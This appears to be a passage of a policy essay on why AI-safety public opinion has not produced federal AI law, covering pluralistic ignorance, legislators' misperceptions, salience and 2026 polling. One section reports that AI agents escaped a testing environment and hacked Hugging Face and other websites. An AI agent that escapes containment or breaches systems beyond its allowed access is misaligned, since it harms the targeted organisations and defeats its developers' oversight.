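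Uncertainty may also explain some of the gap. Many respondents answered about 50%, as people often do when they have no idea, and this makes any popular policy look underestimated. If everyone had answered 50% for the carbon tax, the average would have been 17 points too low. It was 30 points too low, so guesses of 50% would not explain the other 13 points. The average estimates also stayed between 37% and 43%, while actual support for the policies ranged from 66% to 80%. Respondents seem to have had a general impression that climate policy is unpopular and little sense of which policies are more popular than others.

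People tend to assume that others are like them, which psychologists call the false consensus effect. This effect may help explain why very conservative respondents underestimated support by 33 points and very liberal ones by only 22. But it can't explain why liberals, who mostly support these policies, also underestimated support.

Another explanation, from the review of pluralistic ignorance, is that a group's most visible members are often unrepresentative. Prison guards with the harshest views, for example, tend to make themselves spokesmen for the rest, so guards think their colleagues are harsher than they are. Sparkman and colleagues suggest that news coverage has made opponents of climate policy similarly prominent. But regular consumers of every kind of news outlet in their survey underestimated public support by about 25 to 30 points, so no single outlet can be responsible.

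People in other countries make the same mistake. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (Powdthavee and Geiger, 2026) draws on a survey of 125 countries in which 69% of people were willing to give 1% of their income to fight climate change. On average, people thought that only 43% were willing. Respondents guessed higher in countries where more people were willing, so they had some sense of the opinion around them.

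It is harder to show that these mistakes hold back policy. Sparkman and colleagues argue that they discourage people from discussing climate change and organising around it, and may help explain why the United States had no major national climate law. But the study measured beliefs, not their effect on behaviour. President Biden signed the Inflation Reduction Act, the largest climate spending law in American history, in August 2022, a week before the article came out. Democrats had passed it without any Republican votes, under budget rules that avoid the Senate's 60-vote requirement. Nothing suggests that the public had corrected its misperceptions by then. The law mostly used subsidies, however, so misperception could still have helped keep a carbon tax out of it.

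Powdthavee and Geiger describe the evidence on correcting such misperceptions as mixed, with the best results where people's estimates are furthest from the truth.

### What people think others think about AI

Nobody appears to have published a survey that asks people how many others support AI regulation, so there are no public guesses to compare with the majorities that pollsters have found.

The closest research is about how much people think others like AI. *Underestimation of Others' Attitudes Toward AI* (*Journal of Applied Social Psychology*, June 2026) reports an online survey of 309 people and three laboratory experiments with about 250 participants each. Participants consistently underestimated how positive others were about AI, and this reduced their own willingness to adopt it.

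People who make this mistake would probably overestimate how many others are worried about AI, whereas people underestimate how many others are worried about climate change. If people also overestimate support for regulating AI, those who favor caution think their majority is even larger than it is, and they have little reason to keep quiet for fear of being alone.

But it may not be true of regulation. The research was about adopting AI rather than governing it, and its samples were small. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that some people who expect AI to benefit the country still want more rules for it, so a person could underestimate both how much others like AI and how much they want it regulated.

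Other evidence suggests that worried people could feel outnumbered. *Study reveals a double standard in how we view AI-assisted communication* (Setionago, 2026) describes research in which people expected others to use AI for communication more than they would themselves. Chatbot use is also easier to notice than worry about superintelligence, so someone surrounded by users may conclude that everyone else is comfortable with AI. People also tend to be slow to notice changes in private opinion. *A century of pluralistic ignorance* describes white Americans who had stopped supporting segregation but thought that most others still supported it. Calls to slow AI were close to taboo in the tech industry in early 2023, and people who formed an impression of others' opinions then may not have updated it.

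A pollster could settle much of this with one extra question. The AI Policy Institute, for example, could ask a separate sample to guess what share of voters prefer mandatory standards to no regulation, which was 78% in its June poll. If the average guess was 40%, supporters might be staying quiet because they don't realize they are in the majority, but a guess of about three-quarters would rule out that explanation.

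### Do politicians know what their voters want?

Politicians' mistakes about public opinion could affect policy more directly, because politicians vote on the bills. In *Bias In Perceptions of Public Opinion Among Political Elites*, Broockman and Skovron (2017) compared what politicians thought their constituents wanted with estimates of what they actually wanted. They collected 3,765 survey responses in 2012 and 2014, covering nine issues. Politicians of both parties overestimated support for conservative policies, by more than 20 percentage points on gun control. In districts where most people favoured same-sex marriage, Republican politicians believed on average that their constituents opposed it by three to one.

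The politicians estimated the differences between districts accurately, but they overestimated how conservative their constituents were overall. Broockman and Skovron suspect that this is partly because Republicans contact politicians more often, which can skew a politician's impression of the district. In 2008, Republican citizens were 39% more likely than Democrats to say they had contacted their House member's office to express an opinion.

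These results can't show which way politicians misjudge public opinion on AI, because wanting safety tests for frontier models is not a typically liberal or conservative position. They do suggest that it matters who contacts politicians about AI.

Members of Congress rely on their aides for much of their information about what constituents think. *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes, 2018) surveyed 101 senior aides from 91 congressional offices in August 2016. The aides estimated their constituents' support for five policies, including gun control and limits on carbon pollution. They misjudged opinion on all five, often thinking constituents were more conservative than they really were. Yet 80% said constituents' opinions were very or extremely important in the advice they gave, so indifference does not obviously explain the errors.

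Aides judged their constituents' opinions less accurately when their own opinions differed, and when they had more contact with business and conservative groups than with liberal and mass-membership ones. Close elections did not seem to make them more accurate. In one experiment, aides were more likely to treat a message as representative of their constituents if a business sent it than if ordinary constituents did.

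The researchers also tested whether campaign money affected the aides' thinking, using a method that didn't require anyone to admit it. Aides reported only how many statements on a list were true of them. Some aides, chosen at random, saw a list with an extra statement about having changed their mind on legislation after a group donated to their boss. By comparing totals from the two lists, the researchers estimated that about 45% of aides had done so. This estimate is rough because there were only 101 respondents, and fewer than one in ten of the invited aides took part.

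A congressional aide may hear about AI from a company's lobbyists every week and from a worried voter twice a year. If aides treat those lobbyists as a guide to opinion in the district, they will underestimate how cautious it is. But aides may have better information now than in 2016. *Conducting the Heavenly Chorus*, by Henderson, Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues, examines how congressional offices represent people now that databases and local estimates of public opinion are available.

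Legislators who misjudge public opinion can respond when somebody corrects them. In 2008, the political scientists Daniel Butler and David Nickerson polled New Mexicans about a proposal before the state legislature and sent randomly chosen legislators the results for their districts. They reported in *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?* (2011) that these legislators were much more likely than the others to vote as their constituents wished. Each legislator needed to know only what their own constituents thought, so the effect did not depend on the results being common knowledge.

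Campaigners have tried something similar on AI. On 4 June 2026, the day Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published their draft AI bill, the advocacy group Tech Oversight Project released polls from both members' districts. *Obernolte and Trahan's Constituents Oppose Their Efforts to Weaken AI Laws* (2026) reported wide majorities against weakening protections from catastrophic risk. Few people would favour "weakening" protections, so the result is weak evidence of what constituents thought of the bill itself. The polls may have influenced Trahan's later decision to let states keep stricter rules, but state lawmakers had also objected to the draft and her party had just won an election.

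### What officials think about AI

Officials who share the public's worries about AI may recognise them more easily in others. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) found that support for AI regulation among local US officials rose from 56% in 2022 to 74% in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. These figures describe the officials' own views, and the officials might still have misjudged what their residents wanted.

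Evidence on congressional aides is thinner. HillFaith's *Most Congressional Aides Want Fed/State Mix of AI Regs* reports a survey in which 57% wanted a combination of federal and state regulation and 37% wanted only federal regulation, with almost no difference between the parties. In February 2026, the Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* presented this as support for decentralised oversight. The remaining 6% chose regulation by the states alone or by presidential order, so the reported answers did not include opposing regulation altogether. The survey shows who the aides think should regulate AI, but little about how many want strict rules.

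Aides were much more pessimistic about what Congress would do. In April 2026, Punchbowl News found that only 11% of senior aides (5% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans) thought a federal AI framework was likely to pass in the current Congress, while 43% thought protections for children online were likely to pass. The aides have been right about AI so far. But pessimism can be self-fulfilling, because an aide who thinks a bill is hopeless will advise against working on it, and colleagues who see nobody working on it will become more pessimistic too. Some aides may also have been thinking of the White House's "framework", which would override state laws, so their doubts may not apply to a bill that only set safety standards.

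Members of Congress have sometimes told one another their fears about AI. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Dave Min, 2026) describes a House subcommittee discussion on 16 April at which each lawmaker voiced anxieties about the technology. James Walkinshaw, a Virginia Democrat, feared that federal workers were giving sensitive data to chatbots. William Timmons, a South Carolina Republican, asked whether it should be illegal to make pornographic images of real people with AI. John McGuire, a Virginia Republican, was concerned that an AI system might judge a lethal action immoral and stop American forces from taking it.

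Everyone there could learn that colleagues in both parties were worried, and could see the others learning it too. But different laws would be needed to address their different worries. McGuire's worry could even be a reason to make military AI more obedient, which would not help people who want development to slow down. Common knowledge that colleagues are worried is much less useful to a bill's sponsor than common knowledge that they support the bill.

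The available evidence on British MPs is older. In a 2023 YouGov survey, Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023), 44% of MPs felt optimistic about AI and only 23% felt that they understood its implications for citizens and society. UKTN's *Just 6% of MPs trust regulators to govern AI, survey finds* (2023) reported that 6% of the 108 MPs surveyed thought existing regulators had the skills or expertise to handle AI regulation. Many MPs therefore doubted the existing arrangements well before Labour promised a bill. About half the seats in the Commons went to a new MP at the 2024 election, so these results may not describe today's members.

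### How to test whether common knowledge is missing

A variation on the New Mexico experiment could distinguish legislators who misjudge their voters from those who are waiting for one another to act. Researchers would poll every district about one AI bill and select the districts where a majority supported it. They would then randomly assign the legislators from those districts to receive no results, their own district's results in private, or their own and their colleagues' results at a joint briefing. Afterwards, they would count how many legislators in each group co-sponsored the bill, because co-sponsoring carries more political risk than answering a survey.

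| Effect of private results | Effect of joint briefing | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | Something other than these beliefs is holding legislators back |
| More co-sponsors | About the same increase | Legislators had misjudged their own voters |
| None | More co-sponsors | Legislators were waiting for one another |
| More co-sponsors | A clearly larger increase | Both problems mattered |

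The joint briefing might also work because legislators dislike ignoring their voters in front of colleagues. To check this, researchers could ask each legislator before and after the briefing how many colleagues they expect to co-sponsor. If a lack of common knowledge was the problem, the briefing should raise those expectations, and the legislators whose expectations rose most should be the most likely to co-sponsor. Legislators who received private results might also discuss them with one another, which would make the briefing look less effective than it was.

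## Does the gap show that awareness is not what holds policy back?

If most people already think AI is dangerous and governments have still done little, telling more people about the danger may seem pointless. Written out in steps, the argument is:

1. If a lack of mass awareness were the binding constraint on AI policy, policy would follow once most people were aware.
2. Most people have been aware since 2023.
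3. Policy has not followed.
4. So something else is the binding constraint.

If the first three steps are true, lack of awareness was not the binding constraint. The last step also assumes that removing some other single obstacle would change the outcome. That assumption fails if two obstacles each block a bill, because removing only one would not get it passed.

### Are most people aware?

Most people know that AI may be dangerous. In YouGov's 2023 poll, 86% said it could accidentally cause a catastrophe. In April 2026, Chapman University asked 1,221 American adults about a list of fears. Gazzetta's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους* reports that 51.9% were afraid or very afraid of AI harming the political process, and 49.7% of AI hurting the economy. These fears ranked third and seventh. Both ranked above climate change and not having enough money for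 the future, according to Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026).

Gazzetta notes that the survey had never asked specifically about AI before, so the result can't show that fear of AI has grown. Marketplace nonetheless presented AI as climbing the list.

Neither of those fears is about losing control of AI, and many people seem to be thinking of their own jobs. Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, found that 27% of workers worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven points from a year earlier. A truck driver in Minnesota told the Associated Press that his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks. He also brought up the film *Terminator*, but said he could do nothing to control where AI was going, the Los Angeles Times reported.

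People recognise the danger of losing control of AI when a pollster names it. In the AP-NORC poll of September 2026, about 80% said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, roughly as many as said the same about protecting workers. Far fewer people, 33% in October, saw a high risk of human extinction. So the second premise holds if awareness means knowing that AI may be dangerous, but not if it means expecting a catastrophe.

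Internet searches also suggest that the worry is shallow. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) found that searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low despite well-publicised warnings from experts in 2023. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when newspapers covered suicides linked to chatbots. People can worry about something without looking it up, so this is weak evidence about belief, but it suggests that few were curious enough to find out more.

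The public may not need to understand the danger well for a law to pass. Most people support rules on aircraft maintenance without knowing what makes an engine fail, and 78% of likely voters already prefer mandatory AI standards to no regulation. Shallow awareness is enough to produce that preference, but it may not lead anyone to base their vote on it. The objection that awareness is shallow is therefore largely an objection about salience.

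### Has there been enough time?

The first premise sets no time limit. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, argues that public support often comes years before a law and that campaigners have to turn it into political demands. Its examples are marijuana legalisation, term limits and universal health insurance, but Congress has still not adopted term limits for its own members or health insurance for everyone. If the lag can last for decades, no amount of waiting would count against the claim that awareness was the obstacle.

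The record of other popular measures gives a rough idea of how much three years should count. In Gilens' data, a measure as popular as most AI proposals had about a 40% chance of becoming policy within four years. If that chance is spread evenly over time, such a measure has a 65% chance of not passing in the 3.4 years between July 2023 and December 2026 (0.6^0.85 ≈ 0.65).

Suppose an observer considers two explanations equally likely. Under the first, only public ignorance set AI apart from other issues, and since 2023 AI measures have had the same chances as other popular measures. Under the second, something else makes a federal AI law impossible for now. The lack of a law is 65% likely under the first explanation and certain under the second, so it should raise the observer's confidence in the second only from 50% to about 61% (1 ÷ 1.65).

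Even if awareness leads to laws at the usual speed, they could come too late, because AI can change a lot in three years, which can be a short time for Congress. Keith reported that Doug Fiefia, the Utah lawmaker, objected to a proposed three-year ban on state rules by saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI".

### Has policy failed to follow?

The third premise is true of Congress and the British Parliament but false of the European Union, South Korea, California, New York and Illinois, which have all passed laws on frontier AI. It is less clear whether public awareness produced those laws. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, a year and a half before ChatGPT, although lawmakers added the rules for general-purpose models later.

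Comparing California with the whole country tests this better than counting how many years the gap has lasted. Californians get much the same news about AI as other Americans, yet California has a frontier AI law and the country does not. If awareness is similar in both, it can't explain the difference. The rules for passing a bill might explain it, since the California law's supporters did not need 60 votes in the U.S. Senate or President Trump's signature. But many of the AI companies and their critics are in California, so its legislators may know more about AI than members of Congress do.

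More states will soon provide evidence. Lau and colleagues report that in November Democrats gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and took full control of six more state governments. If several of those states pass frontier AI laws in 2027 and public opinion does not change, that will suggest that control of government matters more than awareness.

### A toy model of political pressure

Awareness could be necessary for a law and still achieve nothing by itself. A toy model with invented numbers shows how:

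Pressure = awareness × salience × access to decisions

Awareness is the share of voters who know that AI may be dangerous. Salience is the share of those voters who would base their vote on that danger. Access is the share of those who would vote on it whose votes could sway someone with power over an AI bill, such as a senator in a close race. Multiplying the three gives the share of all voters who put useful pressure on the decision. Suppose the bill passes if that share reaches 100 in every 10,000.

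| | Awareness | Salience | Access | Pressure per 10,000 voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 70% | 2% | 25% | 35 |
| Awareness up 10 points | 80% | 2% | 25% | 40 |
| Salience up 10 points | 70% | 12% | 25% | 210 |
| Access up 10 points | 70% | 2% | 35% | 49 |
| Everyone aware | 100% | 2% | 25% | 50 |

Even if every voter became aware, the bill would have only half the pressure it needs. Awareness still matters, because with salience at 12%, the bill would fail if awareness fell below a third.

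The ranking depends on what counts as an equal increase. Ten points of salience is a sixfold rise, and it might cost a campaign far more than ten points of awareness. If any one factor instead rose by a tenth of its current value, pressure would rise by a tenth. Awareness differs from the other factors because it has little room left to grow. It could multiply pressure by at most 1.4, while access could multiply it by 4 and salience by 50.

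The model also shows why the fourth step of the argument is too simple. The bill would pass if salience rose to about 6%, or if access were full and salience stayed at 2%, so no single "something else" is holding it back.

Awareness and salience are not independent in reality, although the model assumes they are. Suppose a campaign makes another 10% of voters aware by explaining the danger so vividly that 20% of them will vote on it. Those voters add 50 to the pressure (10% × 20% × 25% of 10,000), bringing the total to 85. If they cared as little as everyone else, the total would be 40. A campaign's effect therefore depends on the kind of awareness it creates. The model also leaves out policy preference, although some people who know AI is dangerous want their own country to build it first.

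### Why the argument does not cover common knowledge or officials

The polls support the second premise only for awareness. No survey shows that most people have known since 2023 that most others want caution. Common knowledge could therefore still be missing, and that could be one reason salience is low. A voter who thinks she is alone in wanting AI slowed has little reason to raise it with a candidate.

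The gap is also weak evidence about awareness among officials. A federal law depends on a few hundred people, and a national poll of voters doesn't measure what those people know. In spring 2026, officials came close to a strict policy after learning about Anthropic's Mythos model. It alarmed them enough that they considered requiring government clearance before some releases, even though the share of Americans who thought AI was moving too fast was about the same at the end of May as in February.

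Nuclear weapons are an older example. The public had known about them since 1945, but the United States and the Soviet Union signed a partial ban on nuclear tests in August 1963, ten months after the Cuban missile crisis badly frightened their leaders. The crisis may not be the only cause, since negotiations had begun in 1958, but the leaders' fear changed most in those ten months.

Officials can also know about a danger and decide that another one matters more. President Trump says he opposes a slowdown because China would gain an advantage. More evidence that AI is dangerous might not change his mind, because he could accept all of it and still think that falling behind would be worse.

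### The second half of 2026 as a test

In July 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped a testing environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 700 agents had joined the attack. Pointer (2026), in *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast*, reports that agents from major companies also breached the websites of businesses, research institutions and government agencies.

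Warnings from inside the industry followed, including a letter from employees. On 12 September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said he agreed (ANI, 2026, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*). That month OpenAI also cancelled the October release of its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns. Trump dismissed the calls for more regulation, and the White House settled for a voluntary agreement with the companies.

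If awareness were what politics had been waiting for, these events should have raised it. The available polls show no sign that they did:

| Measure | Before the incident | After the incident |
|---|---|---|
| AI is advancing too fast | 65% (YouGov, 29 May–1 June) | 64% (Labow, 24–28 September) |
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life | 55% (Quinnipiac, March) | 53% (Quinnipiac, September) |
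| Technology is the country's most important problem | 1% or less (Gallup, March–June) | 1% or less (Gallup, August–September) |

The two figures in the first row come from different pollsters, so they could miss a change of a few points. The question also can't show whether people who already thought AI was moving too fast became more worried. But neither awareness nor the importance ordinary people give AI seems to have risen much.

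Politicians did come to treat AI as more important. In mid-September, *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) reported that lawmakers were more willing to regulate AI, though the process might not be quick. Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar introduced their bill to ban superintelligence that month. In November, House members from both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which already has more than two dozen members. Lau and colleagues report that the caucus plans to help write bills and to respond quickly when AI systems malfunction or are compromised.

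So politicians became more interested in AI while the share of the public saying AI was moving too fast stayed level. This counts against the idea that politicians would move only after more people became aware. But their interest has not produced a binding federal law. Pointer noted in October that no AI bill was likely to advance soon because Congress was in recess before the midterms. Only about four months passed between the break-in and early December, too little time to pass most bills even with a willing president.

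The attacks of 11 September 2001 show how much a single event can raise an issue's salience. GZERO Media's *Terrorism fades as Americans’ top concern* (2026) reports that a month later, 46% of Americans told Gallup that terrorism was the country's top problem. President Bush signed the Patriot Act, which widened the government's surveillance powers, within seven weeks of the attacks. By August 2026, fewer than 1% named terrorism, but the Department of Homeland Security, which Congress created in 2002, still exists. Brief public attention can create lasting institutions if Congress acts before it fades.

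Comparing the 2001 attacks with the Hugging Face break-in can't separate the effects of salience and access, because both were high in 2001. The attacks killed nearly 3,000 people and the president at the time wanted new powers, while the break-in caused no known deaths and happened under a president who opposed new rules.

### What else changed in 2026

Politicians had other reasons to talk about AI, since data centres were already unpopular before the break-in. Jones (2026), in *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, found in May that seven in ten Americans opposed having one built locally, and 48% were strongly opposed. A candidate who attacked data centres in October may have been responding to concern about electricity bills rather than about rogue agents.

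With an election approaching, candidates had a reason to take up any issue on which the president looked weak, and only 31% of adults approved of his handling of AI. Fear for jobs had also been rising. But rising fuel and living costs during the war with Iran competed with AI for voters' attention and may have kept AI low in Gallup's rankings.

After the election, a national-security scandal at Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, strengthened a bipartisan push for tighter limits on chip sales to China. Senior Democrats promised to investigate the company and the administration. Congress therefore looks busier with AI in November, but much of that work concerns who can buy chips.

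The 2026 sequence shows that interest in Congress can grow without a visible rise in public awareness. But so many causes were at work that we can't tell from it what effect the break-in and the warnings had.

### Is salience the bottleneck?

Most people favour strong rules on AI but rank it low among public issues. Trippenbach and colleagues think this low salience explains why public support has produced little policy. They argue that elites and institutions decide policy more than voters do in this situation, and they expect the technology lobby to win by default unless at least some groups of voters demand action.

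Data centres are good evidence for this view. Opposition to them was intense as well as widespread, and candidates changed their positions. Data centres are weaker evidence that public pressure can produce a new law, because residents can block a building by persuading one council, while a federal safety law needs agreement at every stage.

### Should campaigners talk about everyday harms?

A campaign to raise salience has to choose what to talk about. In June 2025, the Seismic Foundation, where two of the paper's four authors work, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. AI ranked below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem, but 57% were concerned about its effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. Among parents, 69% worried that their child might develop a romantic relationship with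 an AI. Only 31% of all respondents were confident that AI would benefit humanity.

Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that people see AI as one of several pressures that make life less stable, so campaigners should start with those pressures. They argue that warnings of extinction fail because people avoid thinking about death, misjudge exponential growth and have no personal experience to compare with an AI takeover. The first explanation is the weakest because it draws on terror management theory, and Many Labs 4, a large replication project, failed to reproduce one of that theory's classic results.

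They then tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and the least compelling of four randomly chosen messages. Jobs did best on average, followed by children, and existential risk did worst.

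Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* says that existential risk came last in every demographic group, but the paper itself reports that it came last or second-to-last in most groups and fourth of six themes among people aged 18 to 24.

The test measured which messages people preferred, not whether they would sign a petition or call a legislator. A message can also rank last and still persuade many people. The winning theme was the threat to jobs, but people in focus groups rarely connected that threat with political action and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Messages about children may therefore be more useful to a campaign than their average scores suggest, and their results also varied least.

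The test also took place nine months before the Hugging Face break-in. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that people judge a danger by how easily they can think of examples, and they now have a real example of AI agents escaping a test. In September 2026, Americans rated keeping AI under human control about as important as protecting workers. Rating each goal separately is easier than choosing between them, so these ratings don't overturn the earlier result, but somebody should repeat the earlier test.

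Several organisers quoted by Transformer want a broad movement of this kind. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First says that Congress will deal with AI in some way, and that whichever groups organise will shape the law. John Sherman, who runs the AI Risk Network, cares most about extinction but thinks campaigners have to approach the subject by "side roads", through worries about children and data centres. The existing movement is small. A March 2026 protest in San Francisco against the race to build AI drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people.

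Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, objects that a movement that takes up every concern about AI may end up dropping existential risk. Popular demands, such as stopping data centres, don't always make good policy. He thinks a badly run mass movement could damage the two main assets of AI safety advocates, their experts' credibility and the public's vague support for regulation.

The laws passed so far give his worry some support, since neither Connecticut's AI law nor the local bans on data centres do much about catastrophic risk. McCoy answers that job losses, surveillance and existential risk all stem from a few unaccountable people having too much power. If so, the remedies should overlap. Independent audits, for instance, could examine both how a chatbot treats children and whether a model can escape its developer's control. But the overlap depends on who drafts the bill, so people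 worried about catastrophe have reason to join the coalition rather than rely on it.

### Has anyone given the public a clear warning?

Others reject the second premise and think the public has never heard the danger stated plainly. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI have put much more effort into reaching the public, after their circle spent years treating mass persuasion as a distraction. Transformer reports that they met Sanders in February 2026 and that Soares toured to promote their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Akshyae Singh, who trains people to make videos about AI safety, says the danger isn't hard to explain to people like his parents, but that experts often treat the task as a nuisance.

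If they are right, the polls have measured a vague unease, and a clear warning would create the stronger kind of awareness that makes people vote. Only about a fifth of Americans agreed with Yudkowsky's claim, which leaves many who could still gain that awareness.

The warnings of 2026 are evidence against it, since the heads of leading laboratories called for a slower pace and the share of people saying AI was moving too fast didn't visibly rise. But the people giving those warnings were still building the technology, which a listener could reasonably take as a sign that they didn't think it was so dangerous. Daniel Filan, a researcher at METR, compared the situation to one in which the three biggest oil companies had all been founded by people worried about climate change. A warning from someone who had stopped building it might have had a different effect, but we can't tell from the 2026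 polls.

### Are officials right to discount the polls?

An official might also reject the first premise, on the grounds that policy shouldn't automatically follow a poll. Edmund Burke told the voters of Bristol in 1774 that a representative owes them his judgement, and betrays them if he sacrifices it to their opinion. Burke's view seems to suit AI, because many voters have thought little about the subject and their answers often depend on how the question is worded. On this view, the gap between polls and policy exists partly because representatives are doing their job.

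That is a fair reason to ignore a single poll on a six-month pause, but a weaker reason to ignore the preference for some regulation over none, which appeared under nearly every wording. Officials who discount polls should do so consistently, including polls in which voters say they want to stay ahead of China.

Leicht's position suggests a middle course, in which public support gives officials permission to regulate and experts work out the details. An official could then disregard what voters say about a particular audit rule but still take seriously that they want somebody to check the companies. Burke's argument doesn't excuse inaction either, because a representative who sets the polls aside still has to judge how dangerous AI is.
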